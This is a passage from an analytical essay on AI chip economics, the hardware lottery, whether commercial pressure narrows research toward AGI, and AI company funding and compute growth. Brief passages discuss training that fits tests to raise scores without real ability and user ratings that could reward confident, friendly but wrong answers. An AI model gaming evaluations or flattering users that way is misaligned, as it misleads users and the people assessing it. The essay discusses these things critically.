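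Nvidia has little reason to end the lottery. When an audience member in Singapore raised it, Dally called it "a very good thing". The business logic given in the exchange was that people design algorithms to run well on Nvidia's GPUs and then buy more GPUs. When the questioner asked how to break the pattern, Dally replied, "Why would we want to?", though he may have been half joking.

### Fast and slow lanes

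Specialised chips used to be a poor investment because general-purpose processors soon caught up. A specialised chip that is ten times as fast as general-purpose processors keeps its lead for less than seven years if they double in speed every two years, but for almost 80 years if they improve by 3% a year, about the recent rate.

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Thompson and Spanuth argue that this change is dividing computing into a fast lane, where applications get powerful specialised chips, and a slow lane, where applications depend on general-purpose processors that hardly improve. In an earlier research brief, they attribute the past success of general-purpose chips to a cycle in which sales and improvements each drove the other.

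Specialisation can reverse that cycle. Suppose a new general-purpose processor costs $1 billion to design and has 10 million buyers, so each covers $100 of the design cost. If half of them switch to AI chips, the rest have to cover $200 each, or the manufacturer has to spend less on the design. Either way, general-purpose processors become less attractive, and more buyers leave. A summary by MIT IDE, the institute where Thompson works, calls this process self-reinforcing.

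General-purpose processors have improved somewhat faster than this suggests, because they have also gained more cores and instructions that process several numbers at once. In 2019, Sun and colleagues found that a server processor could deliver more than half the computing power of Nvidia's V100, then one of the fastest GPUs. But their figures were for ordinary arithmetic. With its matrix instructions, the V100 reaches 125 trillion operations per second, about eight times as many as the fastest GPU in their comparison.

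AI researchers whose methods need general-purpose processors are therefore likely to fall further behind each year, even if nobody has shown that their methods are worse.

### How well chips can follow new methods

One objection is that GPUs remain programmable. Merritt reports Dally's claim that complex instructions make them as efficient as single-purpose chips while keeping them flexible. Dally said in Singapore that Nvidia avoids building any particular kind of attention into its circuits because researchers keep inventing new ones. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, used a new form of attention and a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each word. Nvidia's GPUs could run it because they were not too specialised.

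But a GPU that can run a method may still run it slowly, as with capsule networks. On an H100, a method that cannot use 8-bit matrix instructions loses a factor of about 30 in speed. DeepSeek V3 avoided this loss because it still consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

Epoch AI found that chips' arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory speed doubled only about every four. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 20 times as fast in a decade and memory about 6 times. Chips are therefore increasingly suited to methods that do many calculations with each number they read from memory.

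Another objection is that faster matrix arithmetic helps many different methods. *Defying Moore* provides some evidence for this, with measured gains from replacing a V100 with its successor, the A100:

| Task | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2.2-fold |
| Language | 2.1-fold |
| Medical images | 2.1-fold |
| Object detection | 1.8-fold |
| Image classification | 1.7-fold |
| Recommendations | 1.2-fold |

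Every task benefited, though recommendations gained little because that model spends most of its time on small, scattered operations. A researcher can therefore explore a wide range of applications on the same chip. But all six systems are neural networks, so these results provide little evidence about other methods.

Chip designers can also adapt to new methods. Hooker concedes that hardware is catching up with machine learning research in many ways. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which researchers get a small benefit from a shorter number format, and manufacturers then add circuits that make the benefit much larger. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write software for promising hardware before it is widely available, which would help create a market for it.

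This can happen within a few years. Hooker says a new chip takes two to three years to develop, and *Defying Moore* gives about 18 months from detailed design to a working chip. After his 2015 paper, Dally spent four or five years finding a practical way to use sparsity. Blackwell uses a method of scaling short numbers that Nvidia researchers published in 2021.

All of these cases improved neural networks that already had paying users. According to Hooker, a chip makes economic sense only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers prefer methods with proven commercial value. A new method therefore has to show good results on chips that suit its competitors, which is much harder for a method that needs different hardware than for a new kind of attention.

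In 2020, Hooker listed analog, optical, quantum and brain-inspired chips among the directions that struggled to get funding because they had no immediate commercial use. In 2026, Dally still considered non-silicon computing uncompetitive. He proposed, as a long-term goal, GPUs with configurable sections that software could turn into circuits for whatever method it needs. That could weaken the hardware lottery, but he said Nvidia was still far from that goal.

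Meanwhile, chips for existing methods can still improve. Dally's 2023 slides describe a small experimental chip for Transformers that performs about 96 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 10 trillion for the H100, according to The Next Platform. A small test circuit is much easier to make efficient than a complete GPU, but such results give manufacturers a reason to keep building for Transformers before they try something riskier.

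### Who pays for better chips

Keeping Moore's law going has required more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, reported that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that reduces it to about an eighteenth in four decades.

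If the number of researchers stayed the same and their productivity kept falling by 6.8% a year, the growth rate of density would halve in about ten years, and a doubling that now takes two years would take about four. Chipmakers therefore have to keep increasing their research spending to maintain the current rate of progress, and they need customers to pay for it.

Chipmakers also need their suppliers to be ready at the same time. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software, often from separate companies, and none of them wants to invest years before the others. Moore's law gave them a shared schedule. From the 1990s, the industry also published formal roadmaps of what future chips would need and when. But a roadmap coordinates investment only as long as companies expect the chips to sell.

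The buyers of AI chips are mostly companies that train and run large neural networks. Dally estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew 10-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. A single GPU became about 5,000 times as fast, so the remaining factor of 2,000 had to come mainly from using more GPUs.

Selling many chips makes an expensive design affordable. Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years of work. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that comes to $900 million. A company that sells a million GPUs can recover the cost by adding $900 to the price of each, but a company that sells 10,000 has to add $90,000.

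Chip sales would not necessarily fall if AI research turned to methods that need far less compute. If a new method does each task with a tenth of the compute, customers have to run ten times as many tasks to keep demand the same, and lower prices may lead them to do so. Dally gives the example of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that beat an earlier one, VGG, with about a tenth of the operations. Demand for compute kept growing anyway, and he expects more such gains in efficiency.

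But those more efficient methods were still neural networks that could improve with more compute. Demand for chips would be more likely to fall if a method learned well from little data and gained almost nothing from a larger training run. Developers would then need far fewer chips for training, and only growth in use could offset the drop. If the method also did little matrix multiplication, much of the design work in existing AI chips would lose its value.

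Losing AI customers would probably affect specialised chip designs first. Phones and personal computers also use advanced chips, so their buyers would keep paying for some improvements in manufacturing. Slower chip progress would matter less to AI if the best methods no longer needed so much compute.

The greater risk is that demand falls for a while and then returns. For example, researchers might adopt a method that seems to need little compute, chipmakers might cut their investment, and the method might later turn out to need a lot. Designing a new GPU would take a few years, but Hooker cites an estimate that hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop. A temporary change in research direction could therefore slow chip progress long after demand had recovered.

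## The view that commerce draws research away from general intelligence

Long before language models, critics complained that practical work drew AI researchers away from general intelligence. They mostly said that too few people were working on it, while critics in the 2020s more often say that nearly everyone working on it has chosen the same method.

### The complaint before language models

In *Eye on the Prize*, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson (1995) wrote that AI's main goal was originally to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people. Researchers had since turned to what he called performance programs, which are highly skilled but only in a limited area. Such a program might diagnose blood infections well but be unable to do anything else.

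Nilsson did not want researchers to give up specialised programs. Nilsson (2010) recalls that he wanted "habile" systems, which could learn to use such programs as tools, much as an accountant learns to use a spreadsheet. In 1996 he proposed a challenge of this kind, which was to build a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. It would have to learn jobs its builders had not anticipated.

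In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson explained why researchers lost interest in general intelligence by comparing them to mountaineers. On the way up they developed better equipment, such as reinforcement learning and new ways to reason about probabilities. These methods were so useful that many climbers left the mountain for "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence. Others had left earlier, saying it was nobler to help people with the methods they already had.

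Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, complained in 2000 that the field had produced only "dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel and Pennachin opened their research collection *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) with his complaint. In the introductory chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they disputed the common belief that solving narrow problems one by one adds up to general intelligence. They argued that the best way to build one mental ability by itself is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. If so, a field could make steady progress on narrow programs and still have to redo much of the work to build general intelligence.

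Pennachin and Goertzel thought researchers had given up on AGI mainly because of "the demonstrated difficulty of the problem" and the subject's bad reputation, and they put less of the blame on funders. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running study at Stanford, adds that the general methods of the 1960s and 1970s did worse than programs full of hand-coded expert knowledge in the 1980s. Researchers who only wanted the best results would have dropped the general methods even without pressure from customers.

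Public funders also wanted applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought money for a broad computing programme in the 1980s. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to develop the technology first and find uses for it later. Washington would not pay for that, so the agency's director helped base the proposal on three military systems. So government money would not necessarily have kept researchers working on general intelligence.

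Minsky repeated his complaint at a mathematics meeting. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, written for American Scientist by someone who heard him there, asks whether AI had strayed from the right path or found a better one. Language models have made that question harder to answer. A single model now writes software, translates and answers medical questions, so companies no longer build only narrow programs. Today's critics object instead to how companies choose their methods and how little those companies tell one another.

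### Companies prefer predictable returns

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that spends more on data and chips for pre-training knows roughly what it will get, but one that tells researchers to find something new may get nothing.

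Suppose a company can spend $100 million on either a larger model or a search for a new method. The larger model would almost certainly earn $120 million. The search has a 5% chance of earning $4 billion and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns $200 million on average. The search is the better investment for someone who can afford many like it, but a company that can afford only one and has lenders to repay will probably choose the larger model.

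Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when everyone started doing the same thing. He said this resulted in "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expected companies to return to research, this time with big computers.

Sutskever also argued that testing a new idea takes much less computing power than building the best product. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he thought might equal about two of today's. Patel objected that researchers adopted the Transformer only after it had kept working at larger scales. He said a laboratory with 50 ideas and little computing power might not be able to tell which of them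 is the next Transformer. Sutskever accepted the history but said his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had enough computing power to show whether its approach was right.

SSI had raised $3 billion and had no product. Sutskever said its competitors' much larger budgets were misleading, because a lot of the money pays for inference, engineers, salespeople and research into product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides that money among many projects. His argument is therefore stronger about the share of resources that goes to new ideas than about the total.

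Competition can also affect how companies train their models. Sutskever suspects that developers, who want good test scores when they release a model, design reinforcement learning exercises that resemble the tests. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, unlike one who does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. More practice raises the scores without improving the ability to learn. Commercial pressure could plausibly favour breadth over learning efficiency in this way, but Sutskever offered this only as a possible explanation, based partly on hearsay.

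Sutskever has a commercial interest in this argument, because SSI needs investors to believe that ideas matter more than scale. SSI had planned to develop superintelligence without selling anything first, which would keep it out of what he called the rat race. By the time of the interview, he was less sure of this plan and saw some value in competing in the market, partly because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it.

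### Secrecy slows the spread of ideas

The best-known claim of delay comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, who said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", according to the transcript in the blog post *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024). Chollet created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test how well a person or program works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

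His two reasons were that OpenAI had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and had created excitement that drew resources into language models. Four years earlier, he said, laboratories had openly shared all their best results.

If five laboratories each discover a useful technique and publish it, all of them can use all five the next year, but if they keep their discoveries secret, each may spend years finding the other four. Secrecy also hides failures. Chollet said the big laboratories had tried ARC, done badly and published nothing, so outsiders could not learn which methods had failed. Even SSI, which has no product to protect, keeps its ideas secret. When Patel asked Sutskever how machines could learn as efficiently as people, he said he had opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

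Secrecy may hide the improvements that would help everyone while doing little to stop companies from choosing the same approach. In principle, it could make research more diverse, since laboratories that cannot copy one another have to find their own methods, but a company can imitate a competitor's method without knowing all the details. Once a product shows that large language models work, others can hire people with the right experience and build their own.

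Chollet did not say how he arrived at five to ten years, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. To support his claim, he said that about a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster then because they explored more directions. Another explanation is that they made the easier discoveries first, as may also have happened in semiconductor research.

Chollet also tried to change the incentives by launching ARC Prize with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The competition offered more than $1 million for programs that solve ARC puzzles. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* reports that the organisers wanted to redirect research towards new designs and keep breakthroughs from becoming trade secrets, so winners had to publish their code. The prize money was tiny compared with investment in language models and similar systems, which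 received nearly half of all AI funding in 2023.

### Talent and attention follow money

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with Chollet about language models, calling them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered them "not a viable path".

LeCun's advice on running a laboratory, also from 2024, suggests how a company can lose good ideas even when it employs the right people. He wanted laboratories run by experienced scientists who would judge researchers by more than short-term results and protect unusual projects from upper management. "Planned innovation and 6-months milestones never bring breakthroughs," he wrote. *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* argues that AI companies will find this advice hard to follow because they need products on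 a schedule to earn back what they spent on hardware. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

Sutton makes a similar criticism, although many supporters of language models cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson". In 2025, while presenting his own design for a learning agent, he said that AI had to some extent lost its way as it became a huge industry. He wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions.

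Llion Jones, one of the Transformer's eight inventors, said at a conference in October 2025 that he was sick of Transformers. He argued that the extraordinary amount of money and talent in AI had narrowed research. Investors press for returns, and researchers worry that a competitor will publish their idea first, so both prefer safe projects. He recalled that the Transformer came out of informal conversations among people whose managers had not told them what to work on.

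But those people worked at Google, so Jones's example is better evidence that companies should leave researchers alone than that companies should not pay for research. Investors have also been willing to fund some alternatives, including those at SSI, Sakana AI (which Jones co-founded) and LeCun's new company.

### Why a market may support too few approaches

The economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1989 how a market can settle on one technology by chance, even if another would have been better in the long run. This can happen when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. A research method has this property if its users share software, develop chips for it and train students in it.

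Suppose researchers choose one at a time between methods A and B. Half of them would get a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier user of a method adds 0.1 to its value. A researcher who naturally prefers B will still choose A when:

8 + 0.1 × (users of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (users of B)

This happens once A leads B by more than 20 users. From then on everyone chooses A. If researchers arrive in random order, one method will eventually get that far ahead, and Arthur proved that lock-in is certain in a model of this kind. But early users do not consider how much each method could improve later, so they may settle on the one with less potential. The hardware lottery could work the same way, with chips providing much of the added value.

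An investor can prevent lock-in by paying people to use B until it catches up. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives a reason investors may do too little of this. Some technologies will only become profitable later. If a company improves one of them today, another company will probably improve it further before there is a market for it. The later company then makes the sales, although its product builds on the earlier work.

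Suppose an alternative method will be worth $100 million to whoever has the best version in five years. If there is a 30% chance each year that a competitor overtakes the original inventor, the inventor has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of still being ahead after five years. The inventor can therefore expect only about $17 million and will prefer an improvement to an existing product that earns $30 million now, even though society would have gained more from the alternative.

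Acemoglu concludes that a planner acting for society would choose more diverse research than the market does, and would get faster growth. Researchers can partly correct the market by following their own interests even when those are not the most profitable. This suggests that hiring by companies does particular harm if it leads academics to drop unprofitable ideas and work on the company's product. However, the model covers technology in general and does not measure the size of the effect in AI.

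### When concentration costs time

Whether too little diversity in research approaches delays general intelligence depends on how likely the favoured approach is to work and how quickly the benefit of adding researchers to it declines.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, A and B, exactly one of which leads to general intelligence. Finishing either approach, or finding out that it fails, takes 50 units of progress. A team's progress each year is the square root of its size, so a team four times as large is only twice as fast. All 100 researchers together make 10 units a year, so they need five years per approach. A team of 50 makes about 7.1 units a year, so it needs about 7.1 years. If A fails, everyone moves to B.

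| Researchers at the start | Years if A is right | Years if B is right | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on A | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 90 on A, 10 on B | 5.3 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 50 on each | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Putting everyone on A is faster on average than an even split if A has more than about a 59% chance of being right. But keeping ten people on B is better than having nobody on it unless A's chance is above about 84%, because those ten produce 3.2 units a year on B and would add only about 0.5 to A. Even a field that is fairly confident in its main approach can therefore save time by keeping a small group on an alternative.

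The result changes if returns do not diminish, so that 50 researchers make exactly half as much progress as 100. An even split then takes ten years whichever approach is right. Starting with everyone on A takes five years if A is right and ten if it is not, so it is never slower. Concentration is even more attractive if an approach needs a very large training run before anyone can tell whether it works, which was Patel's concern about small laboratories.

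### Two assumptions behind the claim of delay

The first assumption is that the favoured approach does not lead to general intelligence. Many researchers share this doubt, at least about scaling alone. In a survey of 475 AI experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

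However, an approach can be insufficient by itself and still contribute something necessary. Chollet favours combining neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves the problem. Work on language models could supply part of such a system. Companies have also changed their methods, for example by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to pre-training. About six months after Chollet's claim, OpenAI's o3, which combined these methods, scored up to about 87% on the original ARC puzzles, and he acknowledged the result as a breakthrough. Supporters of language models can cite it as evidence that their approach was on the right path, though critics can respond that OpenAI succeeded only by going beyond pre-training.

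The answer also depends on whether AGI means breadth or efficient learning. Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, which is a test of breadth. Sutskever is looking for an efficient learner, something like a very capable 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

The second assumption is that the money, or at least the people, would otherwise have gone to other AI research. This is doubtful for most of the money, because investors who put billions of dollars into language models expect a profit, and without that prospect many would have invested outside AI. Nilsson expected that the chance to replace expensive workers would create a "strong and irresistible urge" to build machines with human abilities, so commercial interest could also increase the total effort on general intelligence.

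Extra money can make up for a poor choice of approach. Suppose commercial investment increases the field in the example from 100 researchers to 400, all of whom start on A. Together they make 20 units of progress a year, so each approach takes them 2.5 years. Even if A fails, they finish B five years after starting, about two years sooner than 100 researchers split evenly between A and B from the start.

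The assumption is more plausible for people than for money. Companies can raise new capital quickly, but experienced researchers take years to train, so many of the researchers they hire would otherwise have worked on AI elsewhere. The larger field also loses its advantage if moving from A to B takes more than about two years after A stops leading towards general intelligence. That could easily happen if A still produces profitable products and the available chips run B badly.

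## The view that commerce is the way to general intelligence

AI developers argue that research on general intelligence costs so much that only investors and customers can pay for it, and that customers want general systems. OpenAI set out much of this argument in 2019 and 2020, as it changed from a nonprofit laboratory into a company with investors.

### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI started in 2015 with money from wealthy donors and technology companies. In early 2017 its leaders tried to work out how much compute AGI would need. They concluded, according to a later company account quoted in Merchant's *AI Generated Business* (2024), that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Fortune (2019) reported that even a $1 billion endowment seemed too little, because many competing laboratories belonged to cloud-computing companies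 and did not pay market rates for server time. Elon Musk, the biggest initial donor, also reduced his commitment in 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

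OpenAI was right about the scale of the costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion lasts about 20 days. But this is what one approach costs companies that are racing each other. If Sutskever is right that testing a new idea takes much less compute than building the best product, donors could still pay for some of the important research.

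The argument also leaves out governments, which can raise far more money than donors. OpenAI's announcement did not mention public funding. But DARPA's experience in the 1980s suggests that a government might have demanded applications too.

OpenAI's cap on profits did not last. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a letter in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the capped structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort". Competition thus weakened a rule OpenAI had designed to limit investors' influence.

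### Whether sales pay for compute

Anthropic's sales have grown quickly enough to test whether revenue can pay for compute. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts it at about $71 billion on September 30 and $81 billion a month later.

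A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so it differs from revenue already earned. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts Anthropic's actual revenue at $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Futurum Group also warns that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its sales look larger than those of competitors that report net revenue. Gross revenue includes the part of the price that a reseller keeps.

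The next table compares revenue with spending on compute and infrastructure. The figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 come from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The 2023 compute figure is from Epoch AI, and the compute figure for the third quarter of 2026 is calculated from the nine-month increase reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

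| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | about 1,060% |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $9.8 billion | about 58% |

In 2023 investors paid for almost all of Anthropic's compute. By 2026 its sales more than covered its compute costs. The company still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value along with the company. Its operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million.

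In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That suggests customers, not investors, have paid for most of its spending so far.

This is good evidence that revenue can pay for compute, but weaker evidence that it pays for research on general intelligence, because the compute bill includes inference for customers. Anthropic has also committed to spending $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, not far below its current run rate, so it needs sales to keep growing. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, and some of them could cut their spending.

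### Whether buyers reward breadth

When OpenAI (2020) released its first commercial product, it pointed out that most AI systems had a single use. Its service took in text and returned text, so customers could try it on almost any task in English. Early users included a search company, a maker of study tools and the discussion site Reddit.

A general model can be more profitable than a set of specialised systems even if it is worse at every task. Suppose there are 20 markets, and in each one a specialised system costs $80 million to develop and brings in $100 million. Building a separate system for every market earns a profit of $400 million. A general model costs $1 billion to develop and, because it is slightly worse, brings in only $80 million per market. Its revenue is $1.6 billion, so its profit is $600 million. Entering another market could then add as much as $80 million in profit,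 compared with $20 million for another specialised system. With only five markets, however, the general model would lose $600 million.

Anthropic's customers use its model, Claude, for many kinds of work, including coding, research and analysis. More than half of the 500 largest US companies each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. But Futurum Group attributes Anthropic's growth in early 2026 mainly to adoption by businesses and to Claude Code, a programming tool, so the work may be narrower in range than the customer base suggests. Financial Express reports that existing customers' spending grew about ninefold in a year, which could mean they gave Claude new kinds of tasks or just more programming.

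If coding brings in most of a company's revenue, the company has less to gain from making its models better at other kinds of work. Suppose it gets 60% of its revenue from coding and 2% from legal work. An improvement that raises coding sales by 10% adds 6% to total revenue, but one that raises legal sales by 10% adds only 0.2%.

Better coding can make a model more general, because a model that writes and runs programs can also analyse data or operate other software. But coding is unusually easy to train for, because developers can check code automatically by running it. Training methods that depend on such checks may do little for tasks such as advising a grieving family or judging whether a scientific question is worth asking.

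Sales reward efficient learning even less directly. Anthropic mostly charges by use, a model it calls "pay-for-intelligence", so a system that learns a task in fewer steps may bring in less money per task unless Anthropic raises its prices or customers give the system more work.

### What developers learn from users

OpenAI also argued in 2020 that it could not foresee every consequence of its technology, and that real use would show which problems arise. Large numbers of users can find rare failures that laboratory tests miss. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including one. A product with a million conversations a day would produce about ten such mistakes in that time, although someone would still have to notice and report them.

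OpenAI presented this mainly as a way to make AI safe and beneficial. Whether it also makes models more capable depends on what users can judge. A programmer can usually see that code has crashed, so a complaint about it helps show how capable the model is. Someone who asks for tax advice may not discover a mistake for a year, and may meanwhile rate a confident, friendly but wrong answer highly. Training on those ratings would make the model more appealing without making it better at tax.

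Developers can reduce this problem by asking experts to check answers or by waiting for the outcome. OpenAI's announcement included no measurements of how much user feedback improves a model's ability. Even accurate feedback mostly covers tasks people already give the model, so it may broaden the model's skills without teaching it to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly.

### Automating research

AI that can do AI research would be valuable to customers and could also help its developer build more general systems. Mowshowitz interprets this as Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company wants its models to help build better models, and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails.

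Under this plan, concentrating on coding would be less of a diversion, because customers would be paying to improve a skill that AI researchers need. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, though the company's headcount still grew by about 170% in a year. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and a model trained to improve existing products may be no better than the people it helps at finding an alternative method.

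Anthropic also warned investors that its plan to use AI to speed up research may improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026). The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so it does not always choose the fastest route.

### The criticism that companies talk too much about AGI

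Other critics think companies focus too much on AGI, or at least on the word. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, wrote a history of AGI for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, and told it as a business story. When an interviewer asked Altman in 2019 how OpenAI would make money, he said "we have no idea". He added that OpenAI had told investors it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

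Merchant argues that OpenAI used the term AGI most often when it needed money or good publicity. OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement referred to "human-level AI". AGI became central in its April 2018 charter, two months after the company announced Musk's departure, and appeared in the headline when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In May 2024, after a series of scandals, OpenAI announced that it was training a new model on its "path to AGI".

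The timing fits Merchant's explanation, but a company that sincerely believed AGI required billions of dollars would also mention AGI when asking for the money. Merchant notes that OpenAI did not use the term when it announced Microsoft's far larger investment in January 2023, and suggests that ChatGPT was attracting enough interest without it. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if both using the term and avoiding it count as marketing.

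In 2024, Merchant also doubted that AI software would save businesses enough money to justify its cost. Anthropic's later sales count against that part of his argument, although they do not show that its customers have recovered what they spent.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal for researchers as well as companies. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

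- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word for different goals and assume they agree.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals lead to badly designed experiments and claims that nobody can refute.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat political or ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Goal lottery: a goal wins through luck or incentives, much as a method can win Hooker's hardware lottery.
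- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do.
- Normalized exclusion: affected communities, experts in other fields and researchers without large computers have little say in the goals.

The goal lottery applies most directly to commerce. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which they say reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. They also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to recognise AGI only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that test by selling a very profitable programming tool that learns no more efficiently than today's models.

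Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, more variety in goals and methods, and wider participation in choosing them. They concede that they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would be enough. But they argue that a single goal conflicts with variety, and that the term now encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. In their position paper, they argue from examples and do not measure whether laboratories that aim for AGI do worse science.

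### When both criticisms can be true

The complaint that companies promote AGI too much and Nilsson's and Chollet's complaint that the field neglects general intelligence can both be true if companies use the label without doing the research. Suppose a company raises $10 billion by promising AGI, then spends $8 billion on serving customers, $1.9 billion on improving its programming tool and only $100 million, or 1%, on finding out how machines could learn from fewer examples.

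If the company instead spent most of the money on general systems, the complaint about neglect would fail. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would still object, because they dispute general intelligence as a goal. They are even sceptical of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which they fear will become another test on which laboratories chase high scores, but they share his wish for more varied research.

Developers reply that they need products to pay for research. OpenAI gave this reason in 2020, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, has since defended the share of its resources that goes to research. OpenAI had earlier shared the critics' worry. When it announced Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license its technology instead. Less than a year later, it said that its first commercial product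 had sharpened its focus on general-purpose AI.

The two statements are compatible if the product is access to a general model, because customers then adapt the model to narrow uses. The argument is weaker for products OpenAI designs itself, such as ChatGPT, because its staff have to build the features that keep people subscribing.

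## How long computing power for AI can keep growing

Anthropic's sales show that customers will pay for a great deal of computing power. How much further the supply can grow depends on how quickly chips get cheaper, how fast factories and power supplies can expand, and how much more money companies can raise.

### Four growth rates

Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 gives a separate growth rate for each part of the process:

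| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models (since 2020) | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49-fold |

These figures are fairly consistent, although they cover different periods. If a developer spends 3.5 times as much on chips that do 1.49 times as much work per dollar, it gets about 5.2 times the compute. For the industry as a whole, 2.5 ÷ 1.49 is about 1.7, so spending on chips grew by roughly 70% a year.

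Better value for money therefore explains only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending explains the rest.

The growth rate of training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. It also has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025, because those companies now publish less.

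### How much computing a dollar buys

To estimate performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For example, an H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second, so speed gained only by using shorter numbers doesn't raise the estimate.

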